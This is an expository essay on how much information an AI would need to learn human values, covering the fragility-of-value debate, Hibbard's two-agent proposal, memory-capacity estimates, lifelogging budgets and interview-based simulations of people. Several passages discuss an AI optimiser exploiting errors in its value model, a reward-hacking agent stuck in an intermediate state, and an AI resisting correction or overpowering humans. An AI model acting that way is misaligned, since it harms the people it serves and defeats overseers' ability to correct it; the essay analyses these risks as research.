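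I think both sides are right about their own examples. Each of Yudkowsky's imaginary minds lacks an entire value, while Dearnaley mostly discusses wrong details within a body of knowledge that covers everything important. Dearnaley agrees that the fundamentals have to be right. He asks readers to estimate how much of the library is fundamental but gives no figure himself. If 1% of the twenty books were fundamental, 600 kilobytes, or 200 pages, would have to be free of serious mistakes.

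A library would also be likely to omit important information, because authors leave out what every human reader knows. No nursing manual explains why a patient shouldn't relive the same pleasant afternoon forever, because no nurse could make that happen. Yudkowsky similarly worries that labelled examples may not include the distinctions needed to determine every part of the definition being learned.

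Katja Grace is less worried about omissions. In *but exactly how complex and fragile*, she compares them to forgetting nostrils when describing a face. Someone writing the description by hand might forget them, but a machine-learning system trained on faces would usually produce something very like a face. She suggests that even the handwritten description might come close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years. If each person wrote one 1,000-page volume a year, they would write 10,000 volumes, as many as in Dearnaley's larger library.

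### Raising the children of an extinct species

Dearnaley tests his intuition with a story. Humans have spread into space without building an AI far more capable than themselves. They find a planet whose intelligent species wiped itself out, perhaps with an engineered plague, at about our present level of technology. The aliens' bodies and minds were nothing like ours. Much of their ecosystem survives, along with their books, videos and internet, and the humans have learned to translate their languages passably. The humans decide to bring the species back, and they can build artificial wombs and remote-controlled puppets that look like alien parents.

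Opponents of the plan say it can't work because humans are too alien to know how to bring up these children, and getting even a tiny fraction of the aliens' values wrong would doom the children. Dearnaley finds this implausible. The humans can read the aliens' own books on parenting and medicine. They can also train a language model on alien text, describe their plans to it, and see how simulated alien parents respond. The same model can simulate complaints from alien children, such as complaints about bedtimes. The real children can also complain once they learn to talk.

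He puts the chance of a disaster below 10%, such as a nutritional error that poisons all the children in the first year or two. He thinks it more likely than not that the humans would fairly quickly do at least as well as abusive alien parents, and raise a generation able to bring up its own children better. He would start with a small test group.

The story is good evidence against the strongest form of the fragility thesis. The carers share none of the children's instincts and begin with many false beliefs, yet it is hard to believe that 99.9% accuracy would leave the children no better off than 0%. Their care works because somebody can notice most mistakes and correct them before they do lasting harm.

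It also assumes that the humans already want the children to flourish and lack only knowledge. Whether an AI would want people to flourish is in doubt, and extra books don't solve that problem. Participants in the forum discussion about alien zookeepers thought that current language models know in considerable detail how to make people happy, and that the hard part is getting an AI to care about it more than about power or winning.

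Another difference is that the project can try again with a new batch of children if the first ones die. An AI in charge of the whole world has no second group to try again with, so a 10% chance of poisoning everyone is a 10% chance of extinction. The children also eventually grow up and run their own planet, which limits how long their carers' mistakes can last, whereas people looked after by a superhuman AI might never outgrow its care.

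### Errors under hard optimisation

Unlike the carers in the story, a powerful system might try to push lives to some extreme, and then the effect of an error depends on its kind. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, gives two opposite cases. Putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values changes it by about one bit and produces the worst possible result. But if the description behaves like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, a small change moves that point only slightly.

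A toy calculation, which isn't from the proposal, shows both behaviours in one system. Suppose people have a hundred equally important needs, and an AI divides a fixed stock of resources among them. The benefit from each need grows with the logarithm of its share, so the first resources do the most good. Write w_i for the true weight of need i and v_i for the weight the AI has learned, with each set adding up to one. The AI gives each need the share v_i, and the loss is

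Σ w_i ln(w_i / v_i).

If the AI gives one need a tenth of its proper weight and divides the remainder equally among the others, the loss is about 0.014, which is as bad as wasting 1.4% of all the resources. If it gives that need no weight, the loss is infinite. Dearnaley's optimism therefore fits an AI that underweights a need, while Yudkowsky's pessimism fits one that leaves a need out entirely.

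*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a more general result about omissions. The true utility depends on L attributes of the world. The AI's goal mentions only J of them and always increases when one of those J increases. If the AI's optimisation settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the AI has moved resources from it to the mentioned ones. A second theorem shows that the true utility falls below any chosen level if an unmentioned attribute can go low enough. The AI's goal and the true utility can both rise at first, so early success wouldn't reveal the omission.

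Getting a weight wrong can also be disastrous, even when no value is missing from the description. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward M for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can reach the goal again. Somebody mistakenly adds a reward of just M/20 for every step the agent spends in a state that is only useful on the way to the goal. Staying in that state gives a much higher average reward than collecting M once in a long while, so the agent stays there forever and never reaches the goal.

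Dearnaley's percentages also assume that errors turn up more or less at random, but an optimiser picks the plan it rates highest. Suppose an AI considers a million plans and badly overrates one in a thousand. A plan picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being badly overrated, but the plan with the highest score is very likely to be, because overrating raises a plan's score. A commenter under Grace's essay expected any maximiser to find and exploit such errors in its model of human morality.

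Dearnaley knows about this problem, and his conclusion depends on the AI being cautious enough not to push society far outside familiar conditions while its model of human values is still rough. He argues that caution is useful to any agent in the real world, even one that only wants paperclips. But that agent would be cautious about losing paperclips, and would have no reason to be careful with people unless it already gave some weight to what they want.

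He also concedes that his reply fails if the AI is an opponent. Security is one of his examples of a field with a high proportion of essentials, because an intelligent enemy looks for the one mistake that matters. He expects a superhuman AI to win any contest with humans.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can correct the AI after it starts work. Grace describes a race between the speed of correction and the growth of AI's influence, and notes that laws and social pressure already restrain companies and individuals whose aims differ from everyone else's. She thinks imperfect values may be tolerable if no AI takes over suddenly. Yudkowsky also wants a way to recover from errors, but says a highly intelligent agent must itself prefer to accept corrections. That preference would have to be among the parts of the library that are right from the beginning.

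## A stored model of every person

A library describes people in general, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes that an AI learn a model of every living person and use those models to evaluate each future it could bring about. The chapter on learning human values gives equations for this but doesn't estimate the storage required. Other researchers have estimated how much one person remembers, which allows a rough calculation. Models of eight billion people would take about one exabyte (10^18 bytes) if each held what the person has learned, and 80 to 800 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes) if each held as much as a brain can store.

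### Hibbard's two agents

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubts that people can write down their own values. He cites experiments in which men chose which of two photographs of women's faces they preferred. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. He finds translation software more encouraging, because programs that learned statistically from large samples of human language did better than programs that followed rules written by linguists.

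Learning values this way is circular, because an AI must be powerful to learn them accurately, but a powerful AI must already have them to behave ethically. To solve this, Hibbard divides the work between two agents. The first observes the world and builds a model of it but never acts, and the second starts work only after the first has reported its model.

The observing agent has to see how people respond to an AI, so every person gets a surrogate agent that communicates with them and nobody else. Because each surrogate knows only one person, none of them can build a model of society and use it to manipulate people. The observing agent watches all these conversations, along with people's dealings with each other and with their surroundings. From this record, h, it picks the model

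λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) φ(q).

Here q is a candidate program that simulates the world. P(h | q) is the probability that the program gives to everything in the record, φ(q) is how probable the program was before the agent saw the record, and argmax_q means the q that makes the product largest. If φ(q) halves with every extra bit of program, as is usual in this kind of theory, the winning program is the one that minimises

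|q| + log2(1 / P(h | q)).

This is the length of a two-part description like the one Finzi and colleagues use, so the observing agent looks for the shortest description of everything it has seen people do.

Hibbard proves that this agent gains nothing by reporting a false model, because the record is complete before the agent computes its report. The proof applies only to an agent that does exactly this calculation.

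The acting agent uses the model to predict where each possible action would lead. It then asks every modelled person to rate their own life in that future from 0 to 1. The model is partly random and may give different answers on different runs, so the agent weights each answer by its probability. The value of a future z is the average over all N people:

U(z) = (1/N) Σ_d u_d(z),

where u_d(z) is the expected rating from person d. Real people couldn't do this job. If 100 yes-or-no facts were enough to describe a future, there would be 2^100 possible futures, or about 10^30, and nobody could rate them all in advance. A model can produce a rating whenever the agent needs one.

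An agent with this goal could cheat by changing people instead of their circumstances, for example with brain surgery that left them pleased with everything. To prevent this, Hibbard has models of people's current selves rate the future. The agent gives each modelled person an interactive simulation of that future, with sights and sounds, to explore before rating it. The average covers only people alive now, so the agent can't improve its score by creating people who are easy to please. Anyone predicted to be dead counts as 0, because leaving the dead out would reward the agent for killing unhappy people. The agent also has to relearn everyone's values periodically, because Hibbard thinks people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving their old values.

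The average rating can be high even when a few people are miserable. Hibbard considers replacing the average with the lowest rating, following the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. But then if one person rated every future at 0, the agent would have no reason to prefer any future over another. He instead chooses to pass each rating through a curve that is steeper at the bottom than at the top. With the curve f(x) = (3x − x²)/2, for example, raising somebody's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 counts about twice as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

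He also expects the average to filter out inconsistencies like those in the photograph experiment. It should when people's mistakes point in different directions, but it won't remove a mistake that most people share, such as underrating the danger of a technology they have never lived with. Hibbard accepts that having the modelled people look at a future is less accurate than having them live through it, but he expects them to recognise a catastrophe.

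According to Hibbard, this universe doesn't have enough resources to compute the equations exactly. He suggests sampling possible futures at random and splitting the model of the world into modules, with individual people in separate modules that can communicate. The storage this design needs depends mainly on the size of one person's module.

### What one person remembers

The best-known estimate of how much information a normal adult retains from experience comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he used several methods and got answers around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

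Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, compares Landauer's approach to measuring the capacity of a telephone line from the past to the future. Landauer analysed experiments, his own and other people's, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. The test was often true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory could help. In many experiments, a second group took the test without studying the material, and the difference in scores showed how much the first group had remembered rather than guessed. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent memorising and got close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

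*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes how Landauer estimated the number of bits people store to recognize a picture. He modeled each remembered picture as a random code, long enough that a new picture would rarely match an old one by accident, and arrived at 10 to 14 bits per picture. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay on whether a computer could reconstruct a particular person, describes a 1973 experiment in which participants saw 10,000 photographs for five seconds each and apparently became familiar with about 6,600 of them. At 12 bits each, that makes roughly 79,000 bits in 50,000 seconds, or 1.6 bits per second.

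The essay itself treats recognition memory as a way to send a secret message, and calculates that the same feat could carry at most 5,800 bits. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 14 because the brain has to store enough to tell each picture from thousands of others, while a messenger gets only a fallible "seen" or "not seen" from it.

Landauer's lifetime totals, which *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reproduces, run from 0.5 to 3.4 billion bits. The lowest comes from vocabulary, scaled up to fifteen areas of knowledge. The highest assumes that people absorb 2.3 bits per second, the rate for pictures, for seventy years without forgetting anything. Its total implies about sixteen waking hours a day. Another version includes forgetting. If people take in 2 bits per second and lose a billionth of their stored information every second, their memory stops growing when losses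 equal gains, at

2 / 10^-9 = 2 × 10^9 bits.

The agreement between these totals is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them assume that people learn all day at the rate measured in a short experiment. The same essay cites an estimate based on flashcards that avoids this assumption. By that estimate, somebody who reviews cards for ten minutes a day could permanently remember at most 240,000 of them in eighty years. At no more than a kilobyte per card, that is at most 240 megabytes, about twice Landauer's figure. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* reports a higher estimate, which assumes that an average person knows about as much as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains. The compressed encyclopaedia fits on two CDs, which hold about 1.3 gigabytes. That estimate depends on a guess that the everyday knowledge missing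 from the encyclopaedia makes up for the articles a typical person couldn't have written.

Merkle points out that Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle, so the estimate doesn't cover everything a person learns. Merkle also thinks it is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. Landauer's reply to a critic of the estimate, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), makes the distinction stated in its title.

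### The price of a word

Language is the part of memory for which researchers have the most detailed estimate. Mollica and Piantadosi calculated how uncertain a child is about each aspect of English before learning it, and subtracted an adult's remaining uncertainty. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with a range from 0.1 to 5 megabytes.

| What the speaker has learned | Best guess in bits |
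|---|---|
| The distinct sounds of the language | 750 |
| How 40,000 words and idioms sound | 400,000 |
| What they mean | 12,000,000 |
| How common they are | 80,000 |
| Grammar | 697 |

They modeled word meanings in a space with 300 dimensions, where similar words lie close together. Learning a word narrows its meaning from the whole space to a small region. From the distances between words in WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, they estimated that this takes about one bit per dimension, or about 300 bits per word.

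At that rate, the meaning of "dignity" takes up 38 bytes. This assumes that the learner already has the 300 dimensions and knows how things in the world vary along them, and it leaves out the information needed to learn this. The figure is therefore a conditional description length, like the length of the bibliography that Dearnaley would give to an AI that can already read. The paper's lower bound assumes even more prior knowledge, with children born knowing all 40,000 meanings and only having to match them to the right words. That matching takes log2(40,000!) bits, or about 554,000.

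### Ten bits a second and fifty terabytes

We can also put an upper limit on the size of a person's memory by measuring how fast they take in information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed almost a century of measurements and concluded that human perception, thought and action run at about 10 bits per second. A good typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second, and each character carries about one bit. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspect it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so they take in roughly 12 bits per second.

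A person who absorbed 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would collect about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add 0.8 gigabytes for the genome and conclude that a brain never needs to represent more than about 5 gigabytes. Some of the activities they list are faster, including reading (28 to 45 bits per second) and recognising objects (30 to 50). At 50 bits per second, the total over a hundred years would be 20 gigabytes, which would still fit on a cheap memory stick.

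Estimates based on anatomy are thousands of times larger. The brain stores memories mainly in the strengths of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Zheng and Meister multiply 10^14 synapses by 5 bits each and get 5 × 10^14 bits, which they round to 50 terabytes. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives a range of 10 to 100 terabytes in *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) but doesn't derive it.

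The synapse count measures how much the brain could hold if every synapse were set independently and every combination of settings produced a working brain. Zheng and Meister call this a vast overestimate. They suggest that with so much spare room, the brain can store things wastefully, with many copies or with simple learning rules that use space badly. Landauer speculated that the surplus lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* notes that patients typically recover well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the cerebrum to treat epilepsy, although some have side effects. Patients would presumably lose much more if every synapse held unique and necessary information.

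The gap could also mean that the smaller estimates leave out a lot of learning. The essay cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who reasons that because a brain has 10^14 synapses but lives for only 10^9 seconds, it must learn mostly by finding patterns in raw perception. He thinks perception supplies about 10^5 constraints per second, which adds up to 10^14 over a lifetime, or one for every synapse.

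Zheng and Meister answer that unconscious learning of this kind adds very little information. In one well-known experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, and log2(180/40) is only about 2 bits. The same pattern held across their whole field of view, so they didn't have to learn it separately for each part. This argument is convincing for the angles of edges, but it is less clear that a few bits could hold what people know about how cloth folds or how a tired face looks.

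This disagreement doesn't make much difference to a stored population, because everybody learns roughly the same things about cloth and faces. The AI would need to store that knowledge only once.

### Eight billion people

The table multiplies each estimate by eight billion. The last column uses AI Impacts' price of $30 per terabyte, which dates from 2017 or earlier. It covers one copy and excludes electricity and maintenance.

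| What each record holds | One person | Everyone | Storage price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of one language | 1.5 MB | 12 petabytes | $360,000 |
| Landauer's estimate of what people remember | 125 MB | 1 exabyte | $30 million |
| Zheng and Meister's ceiling on genes and learning | 5 GB | 40 exabytes | $1.2 billion |
| AI Impacts' estimate for the brain | 10–100 TB | 80–800 zettabytes | $2.4–24 trillion |

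These totals store everything separately for each person, including what everybody knows. For S bytes of shared knowledge and an average of D bytes for what is particular to one person, the total for N people is

S + N × D.

Storing each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages once, at 1.5 megabytes each, would take only about 10 gigabytes. One bit per word could then record whether a particular speaker knows it. For 40,000 words, that makes 5 kilobytes per person, or 40 terabytes for everyone, about a three-hundredth of the 12 petabytes in the table. This estimate slightly overstates the saving, because people also differ in what they mean by a word, and for words like "fair" those differences can matter a lot.

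Nobody has measured how much of the other 125 megabytes people share. If the common store also held 90% of an average person's memories, the total would fall from an exabyte to about 100 petabytes. At 99%, it would fall to about 10 petabytes. The common store itself would add little to the total, since even a 100-terabyte model of an average brain is only a ten-thousandth of an exabyte.

*How Complex Are Individual Differences?* argues that people differ much less than they feel they do. Many of their traits are correlated, so a few measurements predict a surprising amount, and much of the information in a person's Twitter posts is also in the posts of people they interact with. A person's results on many tests, including intelligence and personality tests, would fit in a kilobyte. At a kilobyte per person, the whole world population would fit in 8 terabytes, not counting the shared model.

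A kilobyte is probably too little for Hibbard's purpose, though. In one study cited in the essay, a small sample of Facebook activity predicted 13% of the variation in measured intelligence and 9% to 17% in personality traits. The acting agent has to know more than this, such as how a particular woman would feel if her sister moved abroad. That depends on her history with her sister, which no personality score contains. Values and memories are hard to separate in a model like this, because people care about particular people and places.

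The same approach could in principle shrink the zettabytes. If people's brains differed only because of their genes and what they had learned, a computer could store one average brain and at most a few gigabytes for each person. To reconstruct someone's brain, it would have to work out how that person's genes and experiences had changed 10^14 synapses, which nobody knows how to do. A short record also couldn't restore the connections that formed at random. But Hibbard's design needs only the ratings that people would give, and two differently wired brains can give the same rating. An exabyte or less is therefore a better estimate for his proposal than 80 zettabytes, as long as the shared model can reason the way people do.

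### Collecting it

Collecting the information from people would cost far more than storing it. In *The Future of AI*, Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, recalls estimating in 2013 that automating human labour would cost $1 quadrillion. Most of that was for collecting one gigabit of knowledge (10^9 bits, the same as Landauer's figure) from each person at the speed people can speak or type.

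Typing a gigabit at 10 bits per second takes about 28,000 hours, or fourteen years of full-time work. If all of the roughly seven billion people alive in 2013 did this, the estimated quadrillion dollars would pay each of them about $5 an hour. The cost is therefore mostly wages, which cheaper computers wouldn't reduce. Storing the result would cost about $30 million.

Shared knowledge could also reduce the cost. If the AI already knew 99% of what a person could tell it, learning the remaining 1% would take about 280 hours, and the cost for everyone would fall to around $10 trillion. But to save that much, an interviewer would have to ask only questions whose answers it couldn't predict, and people don't talk only about what is unusual about them. If one of Hibbard's surrogates talked with a person for an hour every day and learned 10 bits per second, it would need about nine months to collect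 the 1% and 76 years to collect the whole gigabit.

The observing agent would also learn from what people do, which needn't take up any of their time but makes the plan more intrusive. Hibbard admits that his design is very intrusive, and suggests a contract in which people agree to be modelled in return for having their values count. Anyone who refused might have no influence on what the AI did. Researchers can test how much a shorter record would lose, and some have begun to do so by simulating individuals from interviews and comparing the simulations' answers with those of the real people.

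## Recorded lives and interviews

A film of somebody's entire waking life is the opposite extreme from a kilobyte of test results. *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality*, an online essay, proposes that a thousand volunteers wear cameras for five years so that researchers can train a model to predict what each of them would do next. Collecting the film would be fairly cheap, and training a model on it would probably cost several times as much. Researchers have tested far shorter records. A two-hour interview makes a simulation of somebody clearly better at predicting their attitudes, but so far no better at predicting how they share money with strangers.

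### Filming a thousand volunteers

Gordon Bell, a computer scientist at Microsoft, spent years storing his own papers, emails, photographs and web pages. By January 2008 he had 460,000 items, taking up 219 gigabytes. In *Realizing Memex… Digital Capture, Storage, and Utilization of All Personal Information*, Bell, Gemmell and Lueder estimated that such a collection would reach 2.82 terabytes over a life of 82 years. Ten hours of video a day, at half a gigabyte an hour, would take 152 terabytes.

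The lifelogging essay proposes sharper video, at 3 gigabytes an hour. Each volunteer would clip a small camera to their shirt, connected by cable to a battery and a cheap computer at the waist, which would upload the video whenever it has Wi-Fi. The essay's estimates use the August 2024 storage price of $10 per terabyte.

| Item | One volunteer | 1,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Recording device | $300 | $300,000 |
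| Film, 14 hours a day for five years | 25,550 hours | 25.55 million hours |
| Size of the film | 77 TB | 77 petabytes |
| Storage | $770 | $770,000 |
| Recruiting and management | No separate figure | $300,000 |
| Total | No separate figure | $1.37 million |

The budget includes no pay for the volunteers, and paying them a dollar for each hour of film would add $25.6 million. The budget also covers only one copy of the film. The $300,000 over five years would pay for roughly one employee. Filming everyone alive for five years at the same data rate would fill about 600 zettabytes, which is near the top of the range for storing eight billion brains.

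The essay leaves several practical questions open, including how volunteers would get consent from the people they film, whether they could have footage deleted, and how much of their lives they could withhold before the rest lost its value. The last question seems especially important for learning values, because people would probably switch off the camera during arguments, illness and sex.

A published article doesn't show the drafts its writer threw away, or the thoughts and experiences that led to them, so many different mental processes could have produced it. The essay's author expects film of the writer's whole day to rule out more of these processes. A model trained on enough film should be able to predict a particular person's next actions from everything that person has recorded so far. The author also hopes that this would give volunteers a kind of digital immortality.

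This approach could be safer because the model would imitate people instead of pursuing some goal to an extreme. Its values would be no worse than theirs, and at first it would be no more intelligent. Developers could also choose to have it imitate people who want to work on AI safety.

These benefits depend on the model reaching its decisions in roughly the way a person does. The author acknowledges that video guarantees this less well than information from inside the brain. A model could learn a different process that fits the recorded behaviour but acts differently from the person in a situation nobody filmed. The author thinks this risk is "not too great", because film contains so much information about how people think, but offers no experiment or calculation to support this. The author adds that five years of continuous brain scans could be far more informative, if people were willing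 to live inside a scanner.

The limit on intelligence is also less secure than it sounds. The essay quotes Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text is harder than being a person, because some text reports experimental results and news that no human could have foreseen. Film has the same problem, because a model that must predict every frame has to predict the traffic and the weather as well as the volunteer. Developers could grade the model only on what the volunteer does, but a camera on a shirt records little more of the volunteer than speech and hands, so they would first have to infer the volunteer's actions from the film.

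### The cost of training

The essay's budget stops once the film is on disk. A rough calculation, which isn't the essay's, can fill in the rest. The film lasts 9.2 × 10^10 seconds. Suppose that software turns each second into 100 tokens, or 1,000 if it keeps more detail, and that the model has 10^11 parameters. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, the lower rate gives

6 × 10^11 × 9.2 × 10^12 ≈ 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

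and the higher rate gives 5.5 × 10^25.

In 2024, Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and outside estimates for the biggest training runs of 2025 are around 5 × 10^26. Developers seldom publish the figure for newer models, which probably took more. The video model would therefore need between a hundredth and a tenth as much computation as a leading 2025 model. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, the training would cost $7.6 million at the lower rate and $76 million at the higher one. Even $7.6 million is more than five times the cost of collecting the film.

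The number of tokens per second is the weakest assumption. Compressed video at three gigabytes an hour carries about 6.7 million bits per second, which is similar to what the eyes send to the brain. A commenter under *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* cites estimates of 1 to 10 million bits per second for the optic nerves. Even the higher rate of a thousand 16-bit tokens per second keeps only 16,000 bits per second, so it discards more than 99% of the compressed video. The software would determine whether details such as a friend's raised eyebrow are kept.

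Most of the 77 terabytes of film records the volunteer's surroundings, much of it the same few rooms day after day. If Zheng and Meister are right that people act at about 10 bits per second, everything one volunteer does on camera in five years comes to about 115 megabytes.

### Keeping only the words

A commenter on the lifelogging essay, who was building a simulation of himself from a very long text prompt, called most video useless because a written description could replace it. The simplest version of this idea is to transcribe what the volunteers say and discard the video. A 2007 study found that people speak about 16,000 words a day. At six bytes a word, a thousand volunteers would produce 175 gigabytes of transcripts in five years, while the video would be about 440,000 times larger.

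Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are Women Really (Not) More Talkative Than Men?*, repeated the measurement with a larger sample. *Do women really talk more than men*, an article about their work, reports that the average has fallen to about 13,000 words a day, which would reduce the transcripts to 142 gigabytes. But the University of Arizona's *Do women talk more than men?* gives higher averages for people aged 25 to 64, at 21,845 words for women and 18,570 for men. A group of that age, half of them women, would produce about 220 gigabytes. Individuals differ much more. The quietest participant spoke roughly 100 words a day and the most talkative more than 120,000, so five years of their transcripts would take up about 1.1 megabytes and 1.3 gigabytes.

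The next table also includes a middle option, in which software adds a 50-word description of the scene every minute. The text figures use four bytes per token and exclude the cost of transcribing and describing the film.

| Record of 1,000 people over five years | Size | Training a model with 10^11 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 77 petabytes | 5.5 × 10^24 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Their speech and a description of each minute | 635 GB | 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
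| Their speech alone | 175 GB | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

If people talk at 150 words a minute, 16,000 words take less than two hours, so the transcript contains nothing from the other twelve hours. It also leaves out tone of voice, what other people say, and everything people do without comment, such as crossing the road to avoid somebody. The essayist made a similar point to a reader who had built an app to record his own computer use. The essayist thought a model of such recordings might be surprisingly powerful, but wanted video for the subtler parts of life, such as laughing at a barista's joke.

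Written descriptions would restore some of this, but the software would have to select what to mention and might leave out the detail that mattered to the person. Everyday talk also reveals somebody's values slowly, because so much of it is about things like meals and travel. An interviewer can ask directly about the person's history and beliefs.

### Two hours of questions

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how much interviews help AI simulate people. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script from an earlier national project, starting by asking for the person's life story, and made up its own follow-up questions. The transcripts average 6,491 words per person, or about 39 kilobytes.

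The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and comparing the two rounds showed how consistent each person was.

In the current version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 reads what a participant provided and answers as that person. The researchers withheld the answers the model had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. They scored the model on 150 of the remaining questions.

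| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview with 80% of it removed | 67.1% |
| Full interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own second answers, and *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) quotes that figure. By that measure the full interview now scores 87%. But giving everybody the most common answer scores 75%, so the ratio makes any method look good. It is more informative to measure how far a method gets from the accuracy of the most common answer to the accuracy of people's own second answers. The interview covers half of that distance, and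 the interview and survey together cover two-thirds.

A much shorter interview than two hours would have been nearly as good. With 80% of the transcript removed, the model had about 1,300 words, or 8 kilobytes, but kept more than three-quarters of its improvement over always guessing the most common answer. Given bullet-point summaries instead, it scored 68.7%, so most of the benefit comes from facts about the person and little from how they talk.

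These few kilobytes are useful only when combined with a lot of prior knowledge about people. Park and colleagues also converted the interviews into lists of numbers and gave them to an ordinary classifier, along with other participants' answers to learn from. It got 61.6% right, no better than it did with five demographic facts. A language model can infer that a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work, even if the student never mentions it. The interviews state the answer to only about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The 39-kilobyte figure therefore depends on the decoder, which is one of the most capable language models available.

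The simulations predicted people's choices in the money games poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.27 when the model was given only demographic facts, and 0.29 when it was also given the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Within each game, the correlation between people's choices and those of their interview-based simulations averaged only 0.11, compared with 0.44 between the participants' own two attempts. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money.

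This failure matters for learning values because people had to pay to be generous in the games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

The researchers paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. At that price, interviewing eight billion people would cost $480 billion, about one two-thousandth of Mahoney's quadrillion dollars, and the transcripts would fill about 312 terabytes. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after they had collected the data and done the first analyses.

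### The person or the average

Ahn and colleagues argue that much of the accuracy of simulations of individuals comes from information about how people in general answer. They examined four datasets, none using Park's interviews, in which language models had predicted individuals' answers. In all four, a rule that always predicts the average answer of the other participants did better than the models, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The rule used those other answers, which the models didn't have, but it used no information about the person.

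They then subtracted the average from every answer, which left only the ways people differ, such as one person liking jazz more than most people do. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so they could separate lasting differences from chance. About 61% of the variation lasted, and most of that was specific to particular questions. The model recovered only about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58% of it.

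Other studies found similar problems. The people in that dataset had each answered more than 500 questions, and its creators had reported that simulations built from the answers were 72% accurate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested such simulations in new studies and found, among other distortions, that they were too similar to one another and relied on stereotypes. Ahn and colleagues reported an average correlation of about 0.2 between a simulation's answers and the real person's. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) used people's writing to predict their personality scores. It found that a low average error often meant only that the model had predicted scores close to typical ones, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

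These results are compatible with Park's. In Ahn and colleagues' data, the model's success depended heavily on the subject. The question-specific differences it recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation on questions about which policies people supported, but only 0.4% on most other subjects. People's differences were about as stable on both. The researchers couldn't tell whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

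The simplest explanation is that a record helps predict answers mainly on the subjects it covers, and Park's interviews cover many of the subjects in the survey. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth collecting to predict someone's exercise habits. This is a problem for Hibbard's acting agent, which would have its modelled people rate futures that no interviewer had mentioned.

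### Ten million choices

Another approach is to train a model on what people do. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each session as text and trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to predict the choices. They graded it only on the participants' responses, a change the video model would also need. They kept the original parameters fixed and added 0.15% more, so the training took about five days on a single chip.

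They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on people whose data it hadn't seen. Its average error score was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models from psychology. The score is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the choice a person made. Converted to bits, the scores are about 0.63 per choice for Centaur and 0.84 for Llama. If this saving of about 0.2 bits held for all 10.7 million choices, it would total about 270 kilobytes. At two bytes each, the added parameters take up about 210 megabytes, nearly 800 times as much, so Finzi and colleagues' warning about measuring information by the size of the weights applies here.

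Centaur also beat Llama on tasks that weren't in its training data. One was a familiar game in which magic carpets replaced the usual spaceships (0.51 against 0.63), and another used logic questions based on a law school admission test (1.65 against 1.92). However, the main tests gave it a participant's earlier choices from the same session, so they don't show that it could predict somebody's choices from a description alone.

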